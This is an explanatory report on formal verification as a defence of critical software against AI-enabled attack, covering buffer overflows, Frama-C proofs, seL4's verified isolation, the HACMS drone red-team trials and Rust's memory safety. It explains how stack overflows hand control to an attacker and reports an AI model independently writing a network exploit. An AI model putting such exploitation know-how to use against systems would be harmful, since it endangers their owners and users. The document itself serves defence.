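# Formal verification as a defense of critical software against AI-enabled attack

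## Software flaws, exploits and what a proof guarantees

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a precise description of what it must or must not do. *QED at Large* (Ringer, Sergey and colleagues, 2020) traces it to a proof that Alan Turing wrote on paper in 1949. Software for building such proofs followed in the 1970s, but writing them still took enormous labor. According to Brookings' *Formal methods as a path toward better cybersecurity*, for a long time only mission-critical projects, such as nuclear weapons, could justify the expense.

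Interest in formal verification has revived because AI systems can now find software flaws cheaply and turn them into attacks. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to make a system do something its owner forbids, and an exploit is a working method of using it. Software makers mostly repair each vulnerability after somebody finds it, whereas formal verification offers a way to remove vulnerabilities before anyone looks for them.

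### How a buffer overflow hands over control

Programmers wrote most operating systems, and much of the software that handles network traffic, in the language C or its descendant C++. Here is a short function in C:

```c
void log_user(char *name) {
    char buf[16];
    strcpy(buf, name);
    /* ... write buf to the log file ... */
}
```

The function sets aside 16 bytes of memory, called a buffer, and copies a name into it. The standard function `strcpy` copies bytes until it reaches the zero byte that marks the end of the text, without checking the size of the destination. A 15-character name fits, with one byte left for the zero, but a 40-character name needs 41 bytes, so the last 25 overwrite whatever comes next in memory.

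The buffer sits on the stack, where a program keeps the working data of each running function. The stack also holds a return address, which records where the program should resume when the function finishes. On most machines this address lies a little way past the buffer, so an overlong name can overwrite it. When `log_user` ends, the processor continues from whatever address is now stored there. If the name arrived over a network, a stranger can choose that address and so control what the program does next, with all of the program's permissions.

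An accidental overflow usually just crashes the program. Deliberate overflows have become harder to exploit because compilers now place a random check value in front of the return address, and operating systems block code on the stack from running and randomize the locations of everything else. Attackers adapted by stringing together fragments of code already present in the program. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., April 2026) reports that Anthropic's model, on its own, wrote an exploit of this type that used 20 fragments and gave anyone on the network full control of a FreeBSD file server.

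The *Secure by Design Alert* from the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA calls buffer overflows "unforgivable defects" because their remedies are old and well documented.

### Memory errors and other flaws

A buffer overflow is a memory error, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not access. Other memory errors include reading past the end of a buffer, which can leak passwords or keys, and "use after free", where a program keeps using a piece of memory after giving it back.

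Logic errors make a program do the wrong thing without corrupting memory. For example, a billing website might check that a visitor has logged in but not that the invoice she requests is her own. The code runs exactly as written, and she can read every customer's invoices. Cryptographic errors undermine the mathematics that protects secrets, for instance when code reuses a random number that should be used only once, or takes measurably longer for some keys than for others. Configuration errors occur outside the program's code, as when an administrator leaves a database open to the internet with its default password.

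The importance of memory errors depends on which software is counted. The essay *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* attributes 70% of all vulnerabilities to them, a figure that fits large C and C++ products better than software in general. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* ranks weaknesses across all kinds of software, and its top four entries are three attacks on web applications and missing authorization checks. Seven of the 25 entries are memory errors, so a technique that eliminated them entirely would still leave the other 18 weaknesses. The list also counts vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, and memory errors account for 39 of those 123.

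### What tests, fuzzing and proofs establish

Developers test a program by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra observed that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that none remain. Blanchard (2020), in *Introduction to C program proof with Frama-C and its WP plugin*, adds that developers tend to choose representative inputs, whereas the dangerous inputs are generally ones nobody expected.

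Fuzzing widens the sample of tested inputs by running a program on millions of automatically generated ones and watching for failures. It has found a great many vulnerabilities, but Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, point to two limits. A fuzzer can try only a finite number of inputs, and it detects only visible failures such as crashes or hangs, so it misses a program that silently computes the wrong answer.

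A flaw in FFmpeg, a video library that nearly every major video service uses, shows how testing a sample of inputs can miss a bug. FFmpeg numbers the slices of each video frame and stores the numbers in a table whose entries go up to 65,535. It also uses 65,535 to mean "no slice here". Real frames contain only a handful of slices, so none of them gets that number. But if an attacker builds a frame with 65,536 slices, one of them does, and the decoder writes outside its buffer. Carlini and colleagues judged the flaw hard to exploit, but reported that fuzzers and human reviewers had missed it for 16 years, in one of the most heavily tested programs in the world, until Mythos Preview found it. Anyone trying to prove the decoder memory-safe would have failed, because they would have had to show that no slice is ever numbered 65,535.

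Fuzzing that finds nothing still gives some assurance. *STADS* (2018), a statistical treatment of fuzzing, estimates the chance that the next generated input will take a path through the program that no earlier input took. This is an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes a new vulnerability. In one example, the estimate was about 2 in 100 million after 100 hours, or roughly one new path every 14 hours at a thousand inputs a second. But the bound holds only for inputs drawn the way the fuzzer draws them, and an attacker who has read the code can construct the frame with 65,536 slices directly.

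A proof is built by reasoning about a mathematical model of every state the program can reach, without running the program. The best-known practical comparison involves CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that it translates programs correctly. Ringer and colleagues recount that a tool for generating test programs found 79 bugs in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two dominant open-source compilers, and none in the verified parts of CompCert.

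### A worked example: copying an array

The function below copies `n` integers from one array to another. The comments that begin with `@` contain hints for the proof and a specification, which is a precise statement of what the function must do. They use the notation of Frama-C, a toolset for analyzing C programs.

```c
/*@ requires \valid(dst + (0 .. n-1));
    requires \valid(src + (0 .. n-1));
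    requires \separated(dst + (0 .. n-1), src + (0 .. n-1));
    assigns  dst[0 .. n-1];
    ensures  \forall size_t k; 0 <= k < n ==> dst[k] == src[k];
*/
void copy(int *dst, int *src, size_t n) {
  /*@ loop invariant 0 <= i <= n;
      loop invariant \forall size_t k; 0 <= k < i ==> dst[k] == src[k];
      loop assigns i, dst[0 .. n-1];
      loop variant n - i;
  */
  for (size_t i = 0; i < n; ++i)
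    dst[i] = src[i];
}
```

The three `requires` lines are the precondition. Before anyone calls the function, both arrays must have room for `n` integers and must not overlap. The `assigns` line allows the function to change only the destination. The `ensures` line states that every cell of the destination equals the matching cell of the source when the function returns.

The proof depends on a loop invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass through the loop. The invariant here, I(i), is that the first i cells match and i is between 0 and n.

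- At the start i = 0. There are no cells to compare, so I(0) is true.
- Suppose I(i) is true and i < n. The next write goes to `dst[i]`, which lies inside the range that the precondition guarantees, so it cannot overflow. Because the arrays do not overlap, the write disturbs neither the source nor the cells already copied. Cell i now matches too, so I(i+1) is true.
- The quantity n − i shrinks on every pass, so the loop ends, and it ends with i = n. I(n) is the result that the `ensures` line promises.

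The argument doesn't depend on a particular length or contents, so it covers all of them. Ten 32-bit integers can take 2<sup>320</sup> combinations of values, of which a test suite might try a few hundred. A person doesn't have to write out these steps. According to a message on the Frama-C mailing list, three automatic solvers proved a very similar contract, while a fourth failed.

Blanchard explains that whoever calls a verified function must prove its precondition at that point and may then rely on its result. If `log_user` used a copying function with a contract like this one, the programmer would have to prove that the name fits in 16 bytes. The name can have any length, so the proof would fail at the line that contains the vulnerability. Adding a length check before the copy would fix the vulnerability and allow the proof to succeed.

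### What remains to be trusted

Specifications can be wrong. Without the `assigns` line above, a function that fills both arrays with zeros would meet the remaining requirement that every cell of the destination equal the matching cell of the source. Blanchard concedes that a cynic could describe program proof as showing only that the code has no bugs beyond those in its specification. Such a proof still rules out every violation of the language's rules and every departure from the specification.

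The guarantee a proof gives also depends on what checks it. Frama-C passes its proof obligations to automatic solvers, and the user has to trust their answers. Larger projects tend to use a proof assistant, such as Isabelle, Rocq or Lean, in which people or AI systems write proofs and a small program, the kernel, checks each step against the rules of logic. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (Avigad, Ganor and colleagues, 2026) explains that the rest of the proof assistant can be complex and even faulty, because the kernel rejects any bad proof its automation produces. An AI system can likewise guess at a proof, because a sound kernel will reject the proof if it is wrong.

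Kernels are also software and can have bugs. In September 2026, the security firm Trail of Bits showed in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* that Lean accepted a bogus proof of the theorem. Anthropic's genuine formalization had taken 13 million lines. The bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1 and was fixed in the first release candidate of 4.34.0.

The trusted computing base is everything that must be right for a guarantee to hold but that the proof does not establish. Some writers use the term for the kernel alone. In the wider sense, it includes the compiler that turns source code into machine code, the processor, and any assumption about the surroundings. *SoK* (2026), a survey of tools for verifying a branch of cryptography, also includes the theorem's wording, since the kernel can accept a vacuous theorem that establishes nothing. For example,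 if the contract for `copy` required n to be both above and below 5, the proof would succeed at once, but no caller could ever meet that requirement. Flaws in the trusted base do occur in practice. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports a buffer overflow that fuzzing found in the runtime code that supports Lean programs, which a verified version of the compression library zlib relied on.

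### How much a proof can promise

What "formally verified" means depends on the property that was proved. The most modest guarantee is the absence of one class of error. Frama-C can generate the necessary checks without a hand-written contract; *CASP* (2025), a dataset of C programs for verification research, lists division by zero, invalid memory access and integer overflow among them. The company Runtime Verification (2026) proved such a guarantee for one component of Android's Binder driver, which runs on three billion devices and handles data that attackers control. The component never panics, meaning that it never aborts on an internal error, whatever bytes an application sends it. The proof does not show that the component interprets those bytes correctly.

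Functional correctness is the stronger claim that a program computes what its specification requires. The array copy shows how this differs from memory safety. Without the `\separated` line, the function would still read and write only inside its arrays, so it would have no memory errors. But if a caller used it to shift an array one cell to the right in place, it would fill the array with copies of the first element.

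Security properties concern what an adversary can learn or change. Confidentiality, in its strictest form, compares two runs of a program P that receive the same public input p and different secrets s and s′:

obs(P(p, s)) = obs(P(p, s′)) for every p, s and s′,

where obs is everything an outsider can observe. Changing the secret must change nothing visible. Integrity is the mirror image, in which changing the attacker's input must leave the protected data as it was. Functional correctness does not deliver either property automatically. The contract for `copy` is silent about running time, so a version that took longer for some values than for others would satisfy it and could still leak them. The essay on cyber resilience gives a security property of the Signal messaging protocol as an example: an attacker who obtains one session key learns nothing about past or future messages. That theorem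 concerns the design of the protocol, and a phone app that implements the design badly could still betray its user.

### The argument for proof as a defense

The case for meeting AI-enabled attack with formal verification rests on four premises.

1. AI lowers the cost of finding and using flaws. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview a thousand times against OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for under $20,000. They came away with several dozen findings, one of them a 27-year-old flaw that lets a stranger crash the machine remotely. It remains open how quickly this ability is growing, and whether it favors attackers once defenders run the same tools on their own code.

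2. Patching is slow. When Carlini and colleagues published, after about a month of searching, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities found. Part of the delay came from the human checks that each serious report went through before a maintainer saw it. Well-staffed projects can move much faster: by the account of Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This*, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in a single month with AI help. The harder question is what to do about equipment that its owners can rarely patch or replace, such as the controllers in a water plant.

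3. Proof, or construction from materials that exclude the error, removes whole classes of flaw. Galois, whose business is formal verification, argues that attackers need one good bug while defenders need to find them all, and that proving a system correct is therefore the last patch it needs. The history of CompCert supports a narrower version of this claim, and the overflow beneath the verified zlib counts against the broad one. How much do verified kernels, memory-safe languages, protective processors and verified cryptography exclude in practice, and how do attackers get round them?

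4. AI also lowers the cost of proof. In CompCert's original 35,000 lines, only 13% did the work of compiling, and specifications and proofs made up the rest. Klaus and colleagues found in early 2026 that AI provers could close routine proof steps about cryptographic code, while people still had to write the specifications and find the loop invariants, a division of labor they expected to shift. Whether AI can do the same for large programs that nobody designed with proof in mind is a separate question, and so is who makes sure that the specifications say the right thing.

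If the premises hold, defenders of critical software should shift effort from fixing individual flaws to ruling out kinds of flaw. That conclusion also depends on how quickly proof and attack each become easier, because easier proof helps little if attack becomes easier faster and most software remains unproved. Somebody also has to choose which programs to verify, pay for the work and install the result. A research team spent ten years on miTLS, a verified implementation of the protocol that secures web traffic, but most of the world kept using the unverified OpenSSL.

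## Verified kernels that keep software components apart

When an attacker takes over a program through a buffer overflow, the damage depends on what that program has permission to do. The operating system's kernel, which is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant, enforces those permissions. It runs in the processor's most privileged mode, with unlimited access to memory and devices, so a vulnerability in it can undo every restriction it places on other software. Linux runs millions of lines of code in this mode, including drivers, file systems and network code. A microkernel includes only the code that must run in this mode, and runs the rest as ordinary programs.

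A separation kernel is a small kernel that isolates software components and permits only the communication its configuration allows. It relies on the processor to check each memory address a component uses against a table that only the kernel can edit. If the table for a drone's camera software has no entry for the memory that holds the encryption keys, no instruction the camera software executes can read the keys, even if an attacker wrote the instruction. An attacker who controls the camera software can still damage anything inside that component and send any messages over the channels it already has. To get further, the attacker needs a flaw in the kernel, the hardware, the configuration, or a component that receives those messages.

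### Capabilities in seL4

seL4 is a microkernel that designers can configure as a separation kernel. A team at NICTA, an Australian research institute, completed the first proof of its correctness in 2009.

The kernel controls access with capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens. Each one identifies a resource and the operations its holder may perform on it. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* explains that a program cannot start or stop a thread (a running sequence of instructions) without a capability to that thread. seL4 keeps all capabilities in its own memory. A program refers to a capability by its position in the program's list, so the program cannot refer to a resource that is missing from the list.

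Components communicate through endpoints, which are kernel objects that pass messages. If component A holds a capability to send to an endpoint and component B holds one to receive from it, A can send messages to B but gains no access to B's memory. When the machine starts, the first program holds capabilities to all available memory. It creates the components and gives each one its capabilities, and from then on the kernel checks every request against them.

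### The chain of proofs

The proof connects four descriptions of the kernel, each more detailed than the last. They differ, for instance, in how they treat the scheduler, which decides what thread runs next.

| Description | How the scheduler appears in it | Size in 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | Any thread that is ready may run next | 4,900 lines of Isabelle |
| Executable specification | A search through queues of threads, sorted by priority | 13,000 lines of Isabelle, generated from a 5,700-line prototype |
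| C code | The same queues, as linked lists in memory | 8,700 lines of C |
| Machine code | Processor instructions that work on those lists | Proof added later |

Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, linked the first three by refinement. Write beh(X) for the set of all behaviors that a description X permits. With A for the abstract specification, E for the executable one and C for the C code, they proved:

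beh(C) ⊆ beh(E) ⊆ beh(A).

In words, the C code can do nothing that the abstract specification does not allow.

Nobody can list all these behaviors, so the team used a technique called forward simulation. They defined a relation R that matches each detailed state s with an abstract state σ. For example, R might match a linked list in memory with a plain set of threads. They then showed that whenever R(s, σ) holds and the detailed version can step from s to s′, the abstract version can step from σ to some σ′ such that R(s′, σ′) holds. If the starting states match, the abstract version can therefore match the detailed one at every later step, so every run of the C code has a matching run of the specification.

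Any property that holds for every behavior of the specification then holds for every behavior of the code. For example, if the specification never lets a program write to memory without the right capability, the C code never does either. Klein and colleagues also proved that the kernel always has defined behavior and that every call to it returns, which rules out buffer overflows, null-pointer errors and infinite loops in the verified code. In their model, user programs can do anything with the memory they can reach, so the theorem also covers malicious programs.

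Refinement does not automatically preserve confidentiality, because confidentiality depends on comparing two runs, while refinement is checked for each run separately. The abstract specification above allows any ready thread to run next. C code that chose the thread according to a secret key would still refine the specification, but anyone who watched the order of the threads would learn something about the key. Confidentiality therefore needed its own proof, with tighter requirements on scheduling.

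A further proof shows that the compiler's output does what the C code does, which removes the compiler from the trusted computing base. The seL4 project reports this result for the 32-bit Arm and 64-bit RISC-V versions.

At the top of the chain, the security proofs start from a policy that states which components may affect which others. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes three results:

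- Authority confinement means that no component ever gains more authority than the policy gives it, however the system develops.
- Integrity means that a component can change only what the policy allows. If A can only send to B's endpoint, then the most it can alter outside itself is B's message buffer and B's state as a waiting thread.
- Confidentiality means that a component learns about another only along paths in the policy. A policy can let information pass from a camera to a filter and from the filter to a motor, and still forbid any direct flow from camera to motor.

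These theorems hold only under certain conditions. Integrity fails if the configuration gives two supposedly isolated components write access to each other. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists other things that must be correct, including the hardware, the assembly code that manages the processor's caches, and about 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel. The confidentiality proof does not cover leaks through timing.

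### What the first proof cost and found

The 2009 kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly language. The proof ran to 200,000 lines of Isabelle and covered about 7,500 of the C lines, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group that continues the work. Klein and colleagues put the effort at 2.2 person-years for designing and writing the kernel and about 20 for the proof. Of those 20, they spent nine on tools and libraries that other projects could reuse and 11 on the seL4 proof itself. They expected the proof for a second kernel of the same kind to take about six.

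Student projects and a port to Intel processors had turned up 16 defects in the C code before the team began verifying it in earnest. Verification found another 144. This nine-to-one ratio probably overstates the advantage of proof over good testing, because the first 16 came from ordinary use rather than systematic testing. Slides from NICTA (2009) list roughly 150 more errors in the design and 150 in the specification, for a total of about 460.

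Most of the defects in the C code were mundane, such as typos and misread specifications, but many could have crashed the kernel or created a vulnerability. In one case, the interrupt controller returned 0xFF when no interrupt was waiting, but one line of the kernel checked for zero. FFmpeg's bug with slice number 65,535 was a similar mistake about a special value.

Changes to the kernel also require changes to the proof. Klein and colleagues added one simple system call in a day and repaired the proof in under a week. Another feature, a single-use capability for replying to messages, changed less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to re-verify, because it broke assumptions that the proof relied on throughout the kernel.

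The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use since 2009. Over the same period, its developers found small defects in every class of unverified kernel code, including the startup code and the assumptions about hardware and compilers. They also found defects in unverified configurations, such as the one that runs a single kernel across several processor cores. The project has an interest in reporting a good record, but the contrast is informative because the same people wrote the verified and unverified parts to similar standards.

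### The unverified rest of the system

The 10,000 verified lines of code are a small part of any real device. Drivers, network code and applications remain unverified, and attackers usually enter through them. seL4's designers argue that a well-chosen partition keeps most flaws in that code from harming the functions that matter. Their example is a quadcopter from High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a program of DARPA, the US military's research agency.

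The quadcopter has two computers. A flight computer runs the motors, and a mission computer talks to the ground station and operates a camera. An attacker who wants to steal the aircraft has to get a false command from the mission computer to the flight computer. The designers split the mission computer's software into four components that run on seL4.

| Component | What it can communicate with | What an attacker gains by controlling it |
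|---|---|---|
| Linux virtual machine, with the camera, WiFi and older software | The cryptography component, by messages only | The camera and WiFi, and the ability to send false image data |
| Radio link | The ground station and the cryptography component | The ability to block or corrupt encrypted messages |
| Cryptography component | All three other components | The keys, and control of the aircraft |
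| Driver for the internal network | The cryptography component and the flight computer | Control of the aircraft |

Suppose an attacker exploits a flaw in the WiFi driver and takes over the Linux system. She has no capability for the internal network, so she cannot send commands to the flight computer. She also cannot reach the memory that holds the keys. She can send messages to the cryptography component, but it forwards only commands that carry valid authentication from the ground station. She could still attack that component with malformed messages, so its code has to be correct. The driver for the internal network must also be correct, although she can reach it only through the cryptography component or the flight computer. With this partition, keeping her from taking control of the aircraft depends on two small components and the kernel instead of all of Linux.

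The argument depends on the capabilities matching the diagram. A system of this size contains tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, and a single misplaced capability could open a path that the diagram doesn't show. The CAmkES tool generates the configuration from a description of the components and produces a proof that the two agree. There is also a proof for the program that sets up the configuration at startup, but it covers a precise model of the program, not its actual code.

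Devices are harder to isolate because many can write directly to memory without going through the processor's address tables. An attacker who controls the driver of such a device might use the device to overwrite another component. Some processors include an IOMMU, a unit that restricts which memory each device can reach. According to seL4's *Verified Configurations*, none of the verified configurations accounts for the IOMMU. A designer can still use one to contain a driver, but has to trust that it is set up correctly.

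Researchers have also started to verify the drivers themselves. At the seL4 Summit 2026, Gus O'Hanley of Galois described a proof about an existing C Ethernet driver and a model of the device that his team built from its datasheet. Liam Murphy of UNSW Sydney warned that datasheets are often wrong or incomplete. His group instead extracts the specification from the hardware's design files, where these are available.

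Partitioning helps less when one large program legitimately needs access to everything valuable. A billing website that shows customers each other's invoices would still do so on seL4, because the faulty program is allowed to read all the invoices. In her keynote at the same summit, Anjana Rajan of the company Atalanta argued more broadly that a system can remain unpredictable even when every component behaves exactly as proved. Someone still has to check that no sequence of valid commands or plausible camera data can bring down the quadcopter. The kernel's proof reduces that analysis by limiting which components can interact, but does not replace it.

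### Attacks on a helicopter and a quadcopter

HACMS tested this approach on the quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. First, a red team of professional penetration testers attacked the original vehicles. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) reports that the team compromised the helicopter within an hour through configuration and memory flaws in third-party components. The team also hijacked the quadcopter in flight.

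The researchers then rebuilt the vehicles in stages and handed them back. In each round, the red team had six weeks and all the source code and design documents, but was not allowed physical access or attacks on the hardware (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017, *The HACMS program*). In the first round the team attacked only the quadcopter, by radio, and found no way in.

In the second round, the red team received root access to the Linux partition after failing to break into either vehicle remotely. This let it run any code there with administrator privileges, but it could not get out of the partition or disrupt the operation of either vehicle. In one test, an attack launched from inside the quadcopter during flight destroyed the vision software, but the aircraft kept flying normally.

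In February 2017, the helicopter flew with a safety pilot aboard while malware attacked its mission computer from a compromised USB stick and from the camera software. The attack took over some subsystems but did not affect safe flight, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*.

"Verified" meant different things for different parts of these vehicles. DARPA's *HACMS* reports that researchers used formal methods to rewrite about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code, much of it in Ivory, a language whose rules guarantee memory safety. Proofs of full functional correctness covered far less code, mainly seL4 and some small safety modules, such as one that keeps the helicopter inside a permitted area. By the end, the new technologies controlled most of the helicopter's software, but its flight computer still ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system without such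 a proof. Cofer and colleagues considered this acceptable because the mission computer stood between the flight computer and the outside world.

The remote attacks therefore tested memory-safe code, authenticated messages and isolation together. The root-access test is more informative about seL4 in particular, since the attackers started with full control of an ordinary Linux system and had only the partition's boundary left to cross. But human testers with a six-week limit carried out all of these attacks, and the program ended in 2017. A more capable attacker may be better at finding places where a theorem's assumptions fail, even though the theorem itself remains valid.

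### The state of the proofs in 2026

For years, the strongest proofs covered a 32-bit Arm processor, while newer hardware had only some of them. Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by members of the original team, announced in August that it had proved confidentiality for AArch64, the 64-bit Arm architecture. Together with earlier proofs of functional correctness and integrity, this completes the argument that the kernel's code isolates applications on that architecture. The work had to account for virtual processors and floating-point units, whose contents can stay in physical registers when the kernel switches programs. *Verified Configurations* lists no machine-code proof for AArch64, so users of that architecture still have to trust the compiler.

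In June, Proofcraft completed the functional-correctness proof of the mixed-criticality configuration on RISC-V. Mixed-criticality systems run critical and less critical software on the same processor, as a car might run its brake control alongside its entertainment system. The standard kernel protects the brake software's memory but does not by itself guarantee it enough processor time. *seL4 State of the Union* (Heiser, 2020) explains that this configuration extends capabilities to time, so a program can use only the time it has been granted. Proofcraft is now moving the proof to 64-bit Arm.

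Another change makes the confidentiality guarantee easier to use. The proof previously required a fixed schedule, compiled into the kernel, that gave each group of isolated programs the same slice of time for as long as the system ran. Since version 15.0.0, a system can load new schedules while running. A designer can give virtual machines long slices while they start up, then switch to shorter ones so that every program responds quickly.

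Multicore processors remain the largest gap. The proof assumes that only one core runs the kernel at a time. Kernel code often breaks an invariant briefly, for example while it adds a thread to a linked list, and restores it before other code on the same core can read the list. A second core could read the list before the invariant is restored. seL4's unverified multicore version prevents this with a lock that lets only one core run kernel code at a time, but Guangtao Zhu of UNSW Sydney reported at the 2026 summit that the lock can add around 50% overhead to critical operations.

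Developers have settled on a static multikernel, in which each core runs its own copy of seL4 with its own share of memory. Each copy is then close to the single-core program that the existing proof covers. In April, Proofcraft reported progress on extending the proofs to this design, but it has not announced a completed proof. At startup, the system must give each copy its own resources, except for memory they are meant to share. Programs cannot move freely between cores, which matters more for a large server than for a drone.

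### Reducing the need for proof experts

DARPA's PROVERS program, which started in 2024, aims to let ordinary engineers use formal methods with less help from specialists. One of its teams, INSPECTA, is led by Collins Aerospace and works on seL4. When INSPECTA began, the proofs covered five of the 29 hardware platforms that seL4 supported. An expert had to update the proof for even a small difference between boards, such as a device's memory address.

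Proofcraft rewrote the proofs so that they hold for a range of such values. In a talk at the seL4 Summit 2025, Gerwin Klein said that the share of supported Arm platforms with a verified kernel had risen from 13% to 90% in a year. Developers had also moved seL4 to one new platform without help from proof engineers. Routine hardware changes therefore no longer need these experts, but new kernel features still do, as the years of work on the mixed-criticality proof show.

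INSPECTA also builds tools for the software that runs on top of the kernel. With one of them, HAMR, engineers describe a system's components and state what each one must do. HAMR then generates Rust code with matching contracts, which an automatic verifier can check. In 2026, John Hatcliff of Kansas State University described AI agents that do much of this work, including modeling, programming and verification, while people validate the properties at set points.

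In the program's first large trial, Collins ran its existing software for teams of drones, unmodified, in a virtual machine on the seL4 kernel, and the software completed a simulated mission. The kernel isolated the software and controlled its inputs and outputs, but did not fix any flaws inside it.

### Who uses seL4

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has worked with seL4 since 2016. It first studied what the proofs guaranteed and how those guarantees fitted its process for approving secure systems. It then invested in the technology, including the AArch64 proofs, and over the last few years it has worked on products and systems that use the kernel.

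Organizations are at different stages of adopting seL4. The Chinese carmaker NIO has developed system services on it and offers SkyOS, a vehicle software stack that covers everything from the hypervisor to the middleware. Kry10 sells an operating system based on the kernel. MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the US Air Force Research Laboratory have built a satellite software platform on seL4, and the contractor DornerWorks is adding a way to run older flight software in a virtual machine while engineers move it to the platform piece by piece. ABB, which makes protection and control equipment for power and transport systems, has evaluated seL4 as a way to update less critical software without disturbing certified functions.

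These accounts come mostly from the developers and contain little information about how many devices are in service or what attacks they have faced. Microkernels in general are already common. Nils Brand of the Fraunhofer institute IESE told the 2026 summit that more than 275 million cars contain QNX, a commercial microkernel from BlackBerry. Martin Dehnel-Wild, Kry10's chief scientist, argued there that wider adoption of verified systems depends far less on stronger proofs than on better tools and on support for customers whose systems keep changing.

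## Memory-safe languages and the evidence that they work

A verified kernel limits what an attacker gains from a flaw in a driver or an application, but it leaves the flaw in place. Memory-safe languages remove one large class of flaws from that code without requiring programmers to write proofs. The compiler rejects code it cannot show to be safe, and adds checks for conditions that can only be known when the program runs.

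Java, Go and Python have offered memory safety for decades. They use a garbage collector, which finds and reclaims memory the program no longer needs. The collector's overhead rules these languages out for most kernels, drivers and firmware. Rust, which Mozilla developed, provides memory safety without a garbage collector, so it can replace C and C++ there.

### How Rust excludes memory errors

Every value in a Rust program has one owner, usually a variable. Passing the value to another function can move ownership there, and the compiler then rejects any further use of the old variable. When execution leaves the block that contains the owner, the program frees the value's memory, and it does this only once because there is only one owner.

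Code can also borrow a value through a reference, without taking ownership. At any moment, a value can have either any number of read-only references or a single reference that permits changes. This program breaks that rule:

```rust
fn main() {
    let mut v = vec![1, 2, 3];
    let first = &v[0];
    v.push(4);
    println!("{}", first);
}
```

Here `v` is a vector, an array that can grow, and `first` refers to its first element. If the vector's memory is full when `push` adds a fourth number, the vector moves to a larger block and frees the old one. The last line would then read freed memory. The equivalent C++ program compiles, and may pass every test in which the vector has spare room. Rust's compiler rejects the program because `push` changes the vector while `first`, a read-only reference, is still in use.

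The compiler also works out each reference's lifetime, the part of the program in which the reference must stay valid, and checks that the value it refers to lasts at least that long. Programmers rarely have to write lifetimes themselves. Brown University's *Validating References with Lifetimes* explains one exception, a function that takes two references and returns one of them. The programmer has to state how long the returned reference stays valid, so that the compiler can check calls to the function without examining its body.

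The compiler often cannot determine which element of an array a program will access, so Rust checks each index at run time. If a program tries to read the 100th element of a three-element vector, it panics and stops. In C, according to Brown University, the program might read whatever is stored where that element would be. A Rust version of `log_user` that copied an overlong name byte by byte would panic before it reached the return address.

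Some code, such as a driver that must write to addresses fixed by the hardware, needs more freedom than safe Rust allows. Inside blocks marked `unsafe`, Rust lets code follow raw pointers, whose validity the compiler does not track, and call functions also marked unsafe. The Rust Project lists three further permissions and stresses that the usual checks on references still apply inside the block. Programmers are supposed to wrap unsafe code in a library, such as the vector type, that safe code cannot misuse.

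### What RustBelt proved

In *RustBelt*, Jung, Jourdan and colleagues (2018) gave the first machine-checked proof that this design can work. They defined a small language, λRust, with Rust's rules for ownership, borrowing and lifetimes. For each type, they stated mathematically how a value must behave to count as having that type, even if unsafe code created it. They then proved that λRust's rules respect these definitions, and that any program that satisfies them has no invalid memory accesses or data races. A data race occurs when two threads use the same memory without coordination and at least one changes it.

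The definitions also give a condition that each library with unsafe code must meet. If every piece of unsafe code in a program is in a library that meets its condition, the whole program is memory-safe. The team proved that λRust versions of several standard libraries meet their conditions, including `Mutex`, which lets only one thread at a time use shared data. The team also found a bug in Rust's standard library during this work.

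The theorem covers λRust rather than the Rust compiler or the libraries as shipped. Jung and colleagues also left out several features, such as the cleanup that Rust performs after a panic. RustSec's *Advisories with keyword 'memory-safety'* includes several advisories from September 2026 about flaws in this area, where a program uses or frees memory wrongly because an element's cleanup code panics partway through. *Corten* (2026) moves closer to the real language by defining the meaning of Rust source code in the proof assistant Rocq, and its developers used it to prove the memory safety of a memory allocator's main functions.

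The compiler remains in the trusted computing base, and it has bugs. *What the 11-year-old Rust borrow checker bug means* (Owen, 2026) describes a bug that for 11 years let the compiler accept safe Rust programs that read freed memory. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model found a five-line example of another such bug when researchers asked it to prove safe Rust sound. The Rust project considers the 11-year-old bug hard to trigger by accident, but such bugs matter more to anyone who relies on the compiler to contain hostile code, such as code from a malicious package.

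### Evidence from Microsoft, Chromium and Android

In 2019, Matt Miller of Microsoft reported that memory errors accounted for about 70% of the vulnerabilities the company fixed each year. In 2020, the developers of Chromium, the open-source basis of Google's Chrome browser, found a similar share among 912 serious bugs. Both figures are for large C and C++ products and include only known flaws. Fuzzers detect memory errors more easily than logic errors, so the share among all flaws may have been lower.

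The Android team began to favor memory-safe languages for new code around 2019. That year, Android had 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities, according to The Hacker News (2025). Google (2024) projected 36 for 2024, based on 27 by September. It put the memory-safety share of all Android vulnerabilities at 24%, down from 76% in 2019. In 2025 the share fell below 20%. The drop in the count is stronger evidence than the drop in the share, because the share would also fall if other kinds of flaws became more common.

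Android has no control group, and Google was also improving the safety of its C and C++ code during these years. Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, therefore compared the languages directly:

| Measure | Rust compared with C and C++ |
|---|---|
| Memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines | About 0.2, against about 1,000 |
| Medium and large changes that developers had to withdraw (rollbacks) | Rate about four times lower than for C++ |
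| Time in code review | About 25% less than for C++ |
| Revisions to changes of similar size | About 20% fewer than for C++ |

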